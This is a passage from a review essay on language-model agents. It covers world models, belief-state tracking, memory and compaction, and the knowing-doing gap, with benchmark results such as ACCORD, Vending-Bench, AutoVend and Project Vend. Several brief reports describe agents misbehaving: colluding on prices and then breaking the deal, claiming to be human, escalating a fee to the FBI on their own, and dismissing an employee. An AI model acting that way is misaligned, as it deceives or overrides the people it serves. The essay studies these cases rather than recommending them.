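2. makes further queries of its own, which can read from the environment but not change it,
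3. checks the proposed action against what it found and against the user's instruction, and
4. approves the action, or rejects it and adds the conflicting evidence to the main agent's context.

It passes on only facts from the environment, not its own reasoning. For the refund, it would read the reservation before the cancellation went through and return the fare type and booking date.

| Model | Test | Ordinary ReAct loop | With ACCORD |
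|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | AppWorld, normal | 63.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | AppWorld, challenge | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | AppWorld, challenge | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | AppWorld, challenge | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | ALFWorld | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | ALFWorld | 80.7% | 88.1% |

More reasoning about an action doesn't help much if it starts from a guess. In another of the paper's experiments, GPT-5-mini criticised and refined its own proposed actions without making new queries, which lowered its success in both environments. The model often assumed something false about the environment and then rejected a good action because of it.

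However, most of ACCORD's gain on the challenge tasks came from two additions to the main agent's prompt, which tell it to explore the environment first and to inspect content instead of guessing. With these alone, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 42.0% to 60.4%, and the checking agent added only another 2.2 points. On the normal tasks, the prompt additions contributed 8.3 points and the checking agent 6.0. GPT-5-mini could evidently find and use the facts, but by default it often didn't. This supports the view that an ordinary harness can supply what is missing, since the instructions are general and contain no airline or shopping rules.

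An agent in AppWorld can easily get an exact answer by sending a query, but an agent in a laboratory has to carry out physical actions well to find anything out. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) gives agents 35 experiments in a physically simulated laboratory, with a goal but no procedure, so they have to decide what to measure, operate the apparatus and read the instruments through cameras. The best of seven leading agents succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks. Telling the agents the method did not solve the problem, so knowing the procedure was not their main obstacle. Giving them exact depth information did not solve it either. They succeeded once the software performed the physical operations for them, although even then they sometimes misread instruments or stopped measuring too early.

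### What competence implies about knowledge

These experiments show that agents often fail when they don't know what their actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that succeed, and proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals has learned a world model, in the sense that one can be reconstructed from its choices.

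The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. A goal can have several stages and offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the largest number of stages it can require.

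In the proof, the agent chooses between gambles. Suppose an action leads to a particular outcome with an unknown probability P. The agent can aim to get that outcome at most k times in 100 tries, or more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of these goals, and a competent agent will pick the more likely one. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, then P must be about 0.3. Someone who watches enough of these choices can work out P without looking inside the agent.

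Let P̂ be the estimate of P that one can recover in this way. The theorem limits its error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n, which must be greater than 1, is the maximum depth of the goals, and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, the agent's chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 80% of the best possible chance.

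If P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, so the recovered probability would lie between 0.43 and 0.57. With n = 11, the error could be as large as 0.22. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as possible, but the bound is again about 0.07 if it achieves this on goals of depth 1,001.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0, the error can be about 0.0045, more than four times P. An agent could therefore meet the standard and still have a poor idea of how often a cancellation command times out.

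But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals that it must achieve with its first action, it may be impossible to infer anything about the probabilities from its choices, even if it always acts optimally. So an agent needs a world model only when success depends on a sequence of steps.

Real agents don't satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly, since they do well on some goals and fail completely on others. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered world model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

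### How far the theorem reaches

An airline agent can't see the whole state of the booking system, and language models usually choose their output partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions, provided that δ is less than ½. Without that limit, an agent could choose between the two gambles by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing but still achieve at least half of the best possible success rate.

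Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension is odd, since it holds even if the agent can't observe anything. The goals in the proof concern the real state, whether or not the agent can see it, and they have no deadline. After the first move, the agent can achieve them optimally by acting at random until the right events occur. It needs to know the probabilities only to make that first move, and it may achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world, and Cifuentes thinks that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. A customer who wants a refund this week has set a deadline, so we can probably learn little about airline agents from the extension.

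Khetarpal and colleagues make the theorem more practical. They show that an agent that is competent with its feasible actions encodes a model of what those actions do, but need not know what other actions would do. For example, an airline agent would have to know what happens when it cancels an eligible ticket, but not what would happen if it deleted the flight.

The theorem counts against Brooks's view that an agent can do without a model of the world, at least for agents with many long-term goals. It gives much less support to the claim that reasoning about actions suffices for acting, because it shows only that competent action requires knowledge of consequences. An agent may have that knowledge and still act badly. Richens and colleagues note, for example, that an agent could learn a world model and then make errors in planning with it. Their original theorem also assumes that the agent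 is given the current state, and so assumes the ability to detect what is feasible now.

The paper also says that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem doesn't require a separate component that makes predictions. It also doesn't restrict how the agent acquired its knowledge, so it allows for an agent that learned everything from text. If the agent is a language model with a harness, some of the knowledge could be in the harness's code.

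### Whether the world model should be a separate part

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks it should be. In a 2022 proposal, he described an agent made of several trainable modules. A perception module estimates the current state, and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module rates how bad they would be. The actor adjusts the sequence until this rating is low, carries out the first action or two, and starts again. The world model predicts an abstract summary of the future and ignores details that don't matter, so it would predict that a car will turn left but not how every leaf on the street will move. Asked to cancel the economy ticket, such an agent would predict that the seat would be released without a refund, rate that outcome as too bad, and look for another option.

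*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on language models instead, mainly because next-word prediction rewards plausible text but does not require a model to keep a consistent account of how the state changes. Very different situations can also produce the same description, so the text may not determine the state. The paper adds that errors accumulate, as LeCun has often argued. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is 37%.

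The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, but both assumptions look doubtful for current models. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Under the formula, even a 50% chance of producing such a plan would require fewer than about one error per 2,500 steps. The models' errors therefore don't accumulate fast enough to prevent very long plans in a fully described environment.

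Alaswad and colleagues also report an experiment with FLUX, a game specified entirely in written rules. They turned the rules into a simulator and trained agents in it by reinforcement learning. These agents won about 79% of their games, while language models that played from text won 11%, making illegal moves and losing track of the state. But the trained agents had both practice at the game and an explicit state, so the experiment doesn't show which of these explains the gap. And since the simulator was built from the written rules, the text did contain the information about how the game works.

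Zhu argues that a world model and a policy need not be separate models. If h is the history so far, a the next action and o the observation that follows, the rules of probability give

p(a, o | h) = p(a | h) × p(o | h, a)

The first factor on the right is a policy, which predicts the action, and the second is a world model, which predicts what the action will lead to. A single network that predicts both actions and observations can therefore serve as either, depending on which it is used to predict. One way to strengthen the world model in a language model is to train it on observations from real environments, as in Qwen-AgentWorld.

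This works only if the predictions hold for the agent's own actions. A network that learned from staff records without seeing the fares could make the error Ortega and colleagues describe and expect refunds for tickets that don't qualify. A separate world model trained on the same records would make the same mistake. Alaswad and colleagues concede that a world model trained only by passive observation may learn spurious correlations.

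A separate world model lets a system store an explicit prediction of the next state, compare it with what it then observes, and detect that something has gone wrong. Alaswad and colleagues consider this the main practical advantage of such a model. This check doesn't require LeCun's architecture. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) use "world model" for any record of its task, environment, tools and limits that an agent maintains and can use to choose, check or revise its actions. Part of this record can be outside the language model, where developers can inspect it. For example, before cancelling a ticket, an airline agent could write down the refund it expects and the fare details that justify the expectation. If the payment record later shows a different amount, ordinary software can detect the mismatch.

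## Keeping state from one step to the next

Persistent state is information about the task, past actions and commitments that an agent keeps from one step or session to the next and that affects its later actions. For example, an airline agent that writes down the refund it expects can use that note only if it is still available when the payment record arrives.

Agents need to keep state because the same observation can call for different actions. Suppose the customer writes "Yes, go ahead". The agent should cancel the flight if it has just offered to do that, but change the date if it has just offered to move the flight to Friday. Or suppose the payment record shows no refund. An agent that hasn't requested one should do so, while an agent that requested one ten seconds ago should wait and check again. A policy that used only the latest observation couldn't distinguish the two cases in either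 example, however well the model understood flight changes and refunds.

### Belief states

The standard model of an agent that sees only part of its environment is the partially observable Markov decision process. Gautam, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *RefactorBench*, use it to describe language-model agents, following a 1998 paper by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra. The agent can't observe the state s directly, but it can hold a *belief state* b, which gives each possible state a probability. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief:

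b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ<sub>s</sub> T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a turns state s into state s′. The sum combines these chances with the old belief to predict how likely each new state is before the agent sees the result. O(o | s′, a) is the chance of observing o if the new state is s′, so multiplying by it gives more weight to states that make o more likely. The sign ∝ means the agent then divides by the total so the probabilities add up to 1.

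If T and O are accurate, the updated belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the next choice, so the agent could discard the transcript without making that choice any worse.

### A refund request that times out

Suppose the agent knows that no refund has gone out, requests one, and gets a timeout instead of a reply. Suppose also that 90% of requests succeed, and that a timeout follows 5% of successful requests and 60% of failed ones.

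| State after the request | Chance before seeing the result | Chance of a timeout in this state | Product | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund issued | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.045 / 0.105 = 43% |
| No refund issued | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.060 / 0.105 = 57% |

An agent that assumed the request had worked, because most requests do, would be far too confident, as would one that took the timeout as proof of failure.

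If the airline's software treats a second request as a new refund, retrying has a 39% chance of paying the customer twice (0.43 × 0.9), while doing nothing has a 57% chance of leaving the customer with no refund. The agent should check the payment record before deciding whether to retry.

The agent then starts its next update from the belief it held after the timeout. Suppose only 80% of refunds appear in the record within a minute. If the agent checks after a minute and finds no refund, the chance that one went through falls from 43% to 13%, which is (0.43 × 0.2) / (0.43 × 0.2 + 0.57). A retry would still carry a 12% risk of a duplicate, so it may be better to wait and check again.

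Software can remove most of this risk. Zhu and Cai note that some operations that change data are not *idempotent*, meaning that repeating them has a further effect. A developer can make refunds idempotent by attaching an identifier to each request and having the payment system ignore repeats. Something has to store the identifier between attempts, because a retry with a new one would issue a second refund. Zhu and Cai describe a similar arrangement in the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. Since July 2026 the core of the protocol has kept no state between calls, but a tool can return a handle for the model to include in later calls.

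A language-model agent normally has to work out the current situation from a transcript instead of calculating a belief state. In a simple test by Gautam and colleagues, a model received a list of preferences in 15 categories, followed by a series of changes, and had to write out the final list. Over 125 random trials, errors rose roughly in line with the number of changes, even though the prompt contained all of them. Newer models can probably follow much longer sequences, judging by the planning results of Corrêa and colleagues.

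### What persists, and how agents lose it

Zhu and Cai object to the phrase "long-term agent" because several different things can persist, and an agent can have one without the others. The table adapts their list to the airline.

| What persists | What it preserves | How the agent can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | Messages and tool results in the model's current prompt | The harness cuts old messages, or the session ends |
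| Episodic memory | Particular past events, such as this customer's complaint in March | A search misses the record or returns an outdated one |
| Resumable task record | Completed steps, pending steps and request identifiers | The system crashes after an action but before saving the record |
| Learned skill | A procedure that worked before, stored as code, instructions or model weights | The booking software changes, or retraining overwrites the skill |
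| Standing commitment | Something to do or avoid until released, such as cancelling only for a full refund | A summary leaves out the condition, or the agent stops acting on it |
| Durable authority | Permission to act, such as a password or a budget | The permission expires, or someone revokes it |

Summaries can lose or distort several of these at once. When a conversation approaches the limit of the model's context, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. "The customer wants to cancel and asked about baggage" describes the refund conversation accurately but omits the condition that made cancelling acceptable. Summaries can also present uncertain events as settled. If "requested a refund, request timed out" becomes "processed the refund", a 43% belief becomes a certainty, and the agent no longer has a reason to check. A harness can prevent this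 by storing conditions, identifiers and unconfirmed actions in separate fields that compaction can't change.

An agent can keep a learned skill after a conversation ends. Zhu and Cai's example is Voyager, an agent that explored the game Minecraft and saved working programs in a library for later use. A library like that could store the procedure for issuing a refund, but not the fact that a particular customer is waiting for one.

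An agent can also record a commitment without keeping it. An intention in Bratman's sense limits what an agent will consider doing, whereas a note that reads "minimum price agreed" may have no effect. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. It may have lost track of the agreement or broken it for profit, and better memory would help only in the first case.

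Some agents now hold authority for months. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the testing company Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and operational control of a café in Stockholm. Another of the company's agents manages a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) reports that this agent decided in August to dismiss an employee. Zhu and Cai argue that lasting permissions carry a different kind of risk from lasting memory, because a password can keep working after the rules or assumptions behind it have changed. An agent could even forget why it received a permission and still be able to use it. They recommend conditions for renewal, a way to revoke access, spending limits and audit records.

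### Does memory make the agent stateful?

Perrier and Bennett argue in their 2025 position paper that memory does not solve the basic problem. They think that to treat something as an agent, we have to be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and recognise it as the same agent later, both within a session and across sessions. Its descriptions and actions also have to be reasonably consistent. They identify four properties of language models that get in the way:

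- A model is *stateless*. It keeps no record of one call when it answers the next.
- It is *stochastic*. It samples its output at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.
- It is *sensitive to wording*. A small change in phrasing can change the answer a great deal.
- It *depends on text*. Its goals, its observations and even the description of what it is all reach it as tokens.

The harness retrieves text from a memory store and puts it in the prompt, but the model itself doesn't change. For Perrier and Bennett, memory is therefore "just another form of context", and the model's next output can still contradict it. They also ask how many agents there are when two share a model and part of a memory store. They conclude that a harness can reduce these problems but can't remove them without giving up some of the versatility that makes language models useful.

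The obvious reply is to consider the model and its memory as one system. Let m<sub>t</sub> be the contents of the memory at step t and o<sub>t</sub> the observation. The model and harness together produce an action and a new memory:

(a<sub>t</sub>, m<sub>t+1</sub>) = F(m<sub>t</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>)

This is an ordinary description of a system with state. F retains nothing between steps, but neither does the arithmetic circuit in a processor, and computers still have state. Defenders of memory find this reply convincing, and it seems hard to resist. If an airline agent writes the customer's condition to a database, reads it back an hour later and declines to cancel, its past has affected its action in the way that matters.

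Perrier and Bennett consider a version of this reply, that only function matters, and accept that how much the four properties interfere is largely an empirical question. The claim that the whole agent is stateless therefore fails, but other parts of their argument survive. Memory can preserve the condition perfectly while random sampling leads the model to respect it in one run and ignore it in the next. Wording still matters because the model reads its memory as text. Two notes from the same conversation, "Customer would like a refund" and "cancel only if the refund is full", can lead to different actions. The model also still depends on text, the narrow channel that Sainburg and Weinreb describe. The puzzle about counting agents doesn't affect whether the customer gets a refund, but it could affect what an agent is authorized to do if it finds another agent's password in a shared store.

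The most useful part of their case comes from a sequel, Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*. An agent may have access to every fact it needs without having them all in front of it when it acts. Let p mean that the customer's condition is in the model's context, let q mean that the fare is, and let ◇ mean "at some step in the recent period". Then

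◇(p ∧ q) ⇒ ◇p ∧ ◇q

but the reverse does not hold. The condition may be in the context at step 1 and the fare at step 2, after the harness has cut the earlier message. If someone asks about either fact separately, the question prompts a search of the memory and the agent answers correctly. When it issues the cancellation, it may still have only one of them.

Perrier and Bennett measure this with two scores. *Weak persistence* is the share of periods in which every required fact appears at some step, and *strong persistence* is the share in which they all appear at the same step. If one required fact appears only at odd steps and another only at even steps, weak persistence is 100% and strong persistence is zero. Searching a memory for text that resembles the current query can keep required facts from appearing together, since a question about investments may not bring up the agent's safety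 rules. A traditional belief-desire-intention program avoids this by consulting its stored beliefs and intentions together.

The proof shows that the gap is possible, but Perrier and Bennett leave measuring it in real agents to future work. Having both facts in the context isn't always enough, since the agents in *ACCORD* often acted against information they had already seen. A harness can close the gap by repeating the condition in every prompt or checking it in code before any cancellation.

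*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), an earlier set of tests, measures persistence by what agents say. In one example, an agent is given the ID 2934 and asked for it three steps later. In the paper's experiments, simulated agents' descriptions of themselves drifted from the original prompt over repeated interactions. Such drift is weak evidence about action, because an agent can describe itself in new words and still issue the right refund.

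### Experiments that change how agents keep state

Rozanov and Rei (2024) tested in *StateAct* whether restating the situation before every action helps a model. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the model wrote down its goal, its location, what it was carrying and where it had been, then a thought and an action. It did this in a single call with no external memory, so everything it wrote came from a transcript it already had.

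GPT-3.5 succeeded in 77% of 134 games this way, compared with 64% using the ordinary ReAct loop, and needed 19 steps on average instead of 31. Its statements about its situation matched a record reconstructed from its actions 88% of the time. Rozanov and Rei also tested the parts separately with five other models and found that, on average, different tasks benefited from different reminders.

| Written before each action | ALFWorld | TextCraft |
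|---|---|---|
| Thought (ReAct) | 58% | 23% |
| State and thought | 58% | 34% |
| Goal and thought | 65% | 30% |
| Goal, state and thought | 66% | 31% |

Repeating the goal produced nearly all of the improvement in ALFWorld, while tracking the state helped most in TextCraft. In a third environment, a simulated online shop, adding the state to the thought lowered the average score from 0.26 to 0.18. The models tested were small or old, and stronger ones may need fewer reminders.

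Gautam and colleagues instead changed what the harness supplied to the model. Their benchmark has 100 tasks that involve reorganising code across several files. The coding agent they used, SWE-agent, showed the model only its last five observations. An average run took more than 58 actions, so the model could easily lose track of its edits. They added a list of all previous edits, which software updated before every call. With the list, the agent solved 43.9% more tasks on average than the original agent and completed 71% more subtasks.

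The original agent solved 12% to 27% of the tasks, depending on how detailed the instructions were, so a relative gain of that size is roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. The exact figure is uncertain because Gautam and colleagues give one of the baselines as both 18% and 22%. A human programmer with five minutes per task solved 87%.

The list restored information that the harness had removed, whereas StateAct repeated information that the model still had. Both could help, which supports Perrier and Bennett's distinction between having access to a fact and having it at hand when acting. The results also support the functional reply, because a modest change to the prompt or harness was enough. In another demonstration, someone else renamed a function while the agent was working. The harness reported the change, and the agent looked at the file again. If the agent had tracked only its own actions,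 it would have had no reason to do so.

### Running a business for months

Longer tests give an agent more chances to lose track of its situation. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day. Each model saw the last 30,000 tokens of its history and could save anything else in a notepad, a table of named entries or a searchable database.

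Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who took the test. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Many failures began with a supplier's email giving an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent tried to stock the machine as if the goods had arrived, but they were not due until later in the day. In terms of belief states, it had treated a likely event as certain. It could have recovered by checking again that afternoon. In one run, Claude instead declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

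More memory did not prevent these failures. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, the agents with more history did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notepad every day but never read it back. Across models, the day the history filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day sales stopped, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns.

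That conclusion is only partly convincing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its history filled up, and by then it had been losing old messages for weeks. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro are better evidence. They stopped making sales long before their histories were full, so they can't have failed because the harness had cut old messages.

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of business with real customers. In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The programmer Willison lists a notes tool among its equipment in *Project Vend*. The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, according to Anthropic's follow-up report (December 2025). The agent also claimed at one point to be a human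 wearing a blue blazer, the sort of unstable identity that Perrier and Bennett worry about.

In the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and gave the agent software for keeping customer records. The project became profitable, though The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still made legal errors. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's text reproduced in MarketNews' *Project Vend* (2026). But the developers kept changing the set-up, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from better records and how much from better models.

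Results in simulation have also improved a great deal. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores agents on their final bank balance. Epoch AI notes that it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and that a run covers many millions of tokens. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism. GPT-6 Astra has since averaged $15,515. Agents that regularly failed to recover from a delivery problem could hardly earn that much, so the failures of early 2025 were not permanent to language-model agents.

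A harder test suggests that keeping notes and learning from them are different abilities. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse, 40,000 yuan and a notebook that survived compaction, for a run of 180 simulated days. They compared the agents with a conventional program that used explicit records of stock, outstanding orders and the last 30 days of demand.

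| Agent | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
| Conventional program | 211 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

All the agents made money, but only one of the five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, beat the conventional program, and it did so in every run. A language model with a text notebook can therefore manage a complicated business for months better than a program with exact records and fixed rules. Kimi K3's results varied widely even though each run began with the same world and instructions, so Perrier and Bennett's point about randomness still applies to some models.

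Shi and colleagues also checked whether agents improved with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45, although changing conditions could explain some of this. The logs contain more direct examples. One Kimi K3 run kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, including 80 more units of an item that had no sales in that period and already had 2,158 units in the warehouse.

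On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units remained. The software rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. On day 168, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them the same way. It could have written a rule in its notebook to check the stock first, but the earlier correction had no effect on what it did five days later.

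## From correct reasoning to correct action

GLM-5.3-Flash never wrote down the stock rule that would have prevented its impossible requests. A more puzzling failure, which researchers call the *knowing-doing gap*, occurs when a model works out the right choice and then makes a different one in the same passage of text. For example, a model acting as an airline agent might write that a fare is non-refundable and that it should warn the customer, then cancel the ticket without a warning.

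### Choosing among buttons

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the gap in a game that leaves little to misunderstand. The player has several coloured buttons, each of which pays a random reward around its own fixed average, and 50 presses to collect as much as possible. Trying a new button may waste a press, but never trying it may leave the best one undiscovered. A standard rule called upper confidence bound (UCB) handles this by giving each button a score:

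score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the player has pressed that button, and t is the total number of presses so far across all buttons. The second term is large for buttons the player has rarely pressed and infinite for a button it has never pressed, so a player following the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

In 64 games, Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted "knowing" as correct if the model's calculation gave the highest score to the same button as the true calculation did, so small arithmetic errors didn't matter. For "doing", they called a press *optimal* if the model chose the top-scoring button, and *greedy* if it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried while an untried one scored higher.

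The model's calculations identified the right button at 87% of steps, or 89% according to the appendix. According to the introduction, the model still made the greedy choice in 64% of those cases, while the results section gives 58% greedy and 21% optimal. The two greedy rates nearly agree if the 58% is a share of all steps, since 58/89 is 65%. Either way, the model acted against its own calculations much more often than it followed them.

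By these definitions, greedy errors can happen only while some button is untried. At those steps, the model counts as "knowing" if it marks the untried button as infinite, which takes no arithmetic. In the paper's sample response, the model calculates scores of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green and marks the other buttons as infinite. It then writes that green has the highest score and that, although the untried buttons are a high priority, green deserves another try.

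In this example, the model makes its mistake in the text, between the list of scores and the conclusion, and then presses the button that matches the mistaken conclusion. Someone who thinks that reasoning about actions suffices for acting could fairly call this bad reasoning. The measure of "knowing" is based only on the scores, so it can't distinguish such cases from those in which a model reaches the right conclusion but presses a different button.

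When the software made Gemma 2 27B try every button once at the start, the model came close to the UCB rule's performance. It could evidently use information about the buttons but didn't gather it on its own.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions by reinforcement learning on the rewards from the buttons. This narrowed the gap between the reward each model earned and the reward from always pressing the best button. The share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. The model also became less likely to copy the most frequent action in its history. The rate of copying fell from 70% to 35% when the history contained few repetitions, but stayed high when it contained many. An extra reward for trying each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

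The abstract says this training narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence is indirect, because the paper compared knowing with doing in the 27B model, but after training it measured exploration and reward in the smaller models.

### Value lost under the agent's own belief

In the button game, everything the model needs is in its prompt. In most tasks, an agent that acts badly may instead have the wrong idea of its situation, or may want something other than what its developer wants. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) tries to separate these explanations. It starts from an estimate of the agent's belief, q, which gives each possible state a probability, and an estimate of the value g that the agent places on each state. If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from state s, the gap for the action a that the agent took is

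R = max<sub>a′</sub> E<sub>s∼q</sub>[g(T(s, a′))] − E<sub>s∼q</sub>[g(T(s, a))]

The first term is the expected value of the best action available under the agent's own belief, and the second is the expected value of what it did.

After the refund request times out, the agent should be 43% confident that the refund went through. Suppose that retrying is worth 1 if the refund didn't go through and 0 if it did, because it would duplicate the payment, and that checking the payment record is worth 0.8 in either case. Retrying has an expected value of 0.57, so an agent that retries has a gap of 0.8 − 0.57 = 0.23. An agent that checks has no gap, although it is just as unsure about the refund. The expected loss from being unsure is a separate quantity, called the value of perfect information. If the best action in each state is worth 1, that loss is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

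The researchers measured these quantities in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved around a 9 × 9 grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent had the key, but no earlier moves, so poor memory could not explain a bad move. To estimate beliefs, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's position, the key and the door from the model's internal activity. They estimated values by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain an agent's choices.

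They made both estimates twice for each of 3,194 decisions, once when the model had to name a move immediately and once when it reasoned in writing first.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to the best moves given its estimated beliefs and values, but it did not make those beliefs more accurate. On states outside their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% after it.

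The absolute numbers may not be comparable, because the researchers fitted a separate set of values for each condition, and the two sets may be on different scales. The gap's share of the total loss avoids this problem, and it also fell, from 69% to 46%. More seriously, the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the model's unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four moves to choose from. Some of what looks like the model's failure to act on a preference may therefore be the researchers' failure to identify the preference. The researchers warn that a probe shows what one can decode from a model, which may differ from what the model uses, and that the inferred values are not its true values. They also studied only one model, in one small, predictable world.

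In three cases from the other experiments, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. When part of the reasoning from one decision was placed after the prompt for another, the model gave a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that suited the inserted reasoning, and about 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. So the written reasoning strongly influences the action, even when it is about a different situation. The model's preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

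### Facts right, action wrong

Some new models, called *System One models*, choose without writing anything. Given a situation and a list of options, they return a probability for each option in a single pass, often in under a quarter of a second. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems, most of them System One models, and compared them with GPT-6.1, which reasons before answering. For each of 19,663 situations from household games, customer service and other tasks, they asked for the next action and, separately, for relevant facts, such as whether the last action had succeeded.

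Among the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The share is high mostly because these systems seldom misread. GPT-6.1 acted wrongly in 30% of the situations where it got at least one fact wrong, compared with 10.5% of those where it got every fact right. It got every fact right in 94% of situations, so if its errors had nothing to do with misreading, about 94% of them would have followed correct reading, but only 85% did.

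Many of the actions marked as errors after GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly were not mistakes. Li and colleagues worked out the consequences of these actions in three simulators and found them as good as the reference answer in 34%, 64% and 96% of cases. In the airline and retail tasks, where the reference was a tool call, GPT-6.1 replied to the customer instead in 16.7% of cases and looked something up again in another 5.3%. The benchmark counts both as wrong, though an airline might prefer such caution before an irreversible cancellation.

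Some of the factual questions may also omit something the decision depends on. To rule this out, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which the facts they asked about settled the answer. Each situation came with four rules in order and an instruction to apply the first whose condition held. The record of events established the relevant facts along with some irrelevant ones.

| System | Decision from the record | From the record plus its own answers about the facts | From a list of the facts alone |
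|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 79.7% | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1% | 82.7% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1, reasoning on | 92.8% | 93.1% | 100% |

JEV, a commercial System One model, could find the facts and apply the rules separately, but it did worse when it had to do both at once. It sometimes skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one that also applied, or acted on a fact that was true but irrelevant. Adding its own answers about the facts to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy, and ordinary code that applied the rules to those answers was right 99.6% of the time. GPT-6.1 did not have this problem. In 60 of its 86 errors, it had at least one relevant fact wrong, so its failures usually came from misreading the record, and its own answers about the facts repeated the misreading.

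Not every model that answers in one pass fails this way. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly from the record 99.1% of the time with its reasoning turned off. But the failure does occur in work like the airline agent's. In 83 customer-service cases, Li and colleagues edited one field of a record so that the rules required a different tool call. Four of the stronger fast systems answered every question about the edited record correctly, yet they changed the call in only 22% to 57% of cases. Such a system might correctly report that a ticket is now uninsured and still cancel it as if it were insured.

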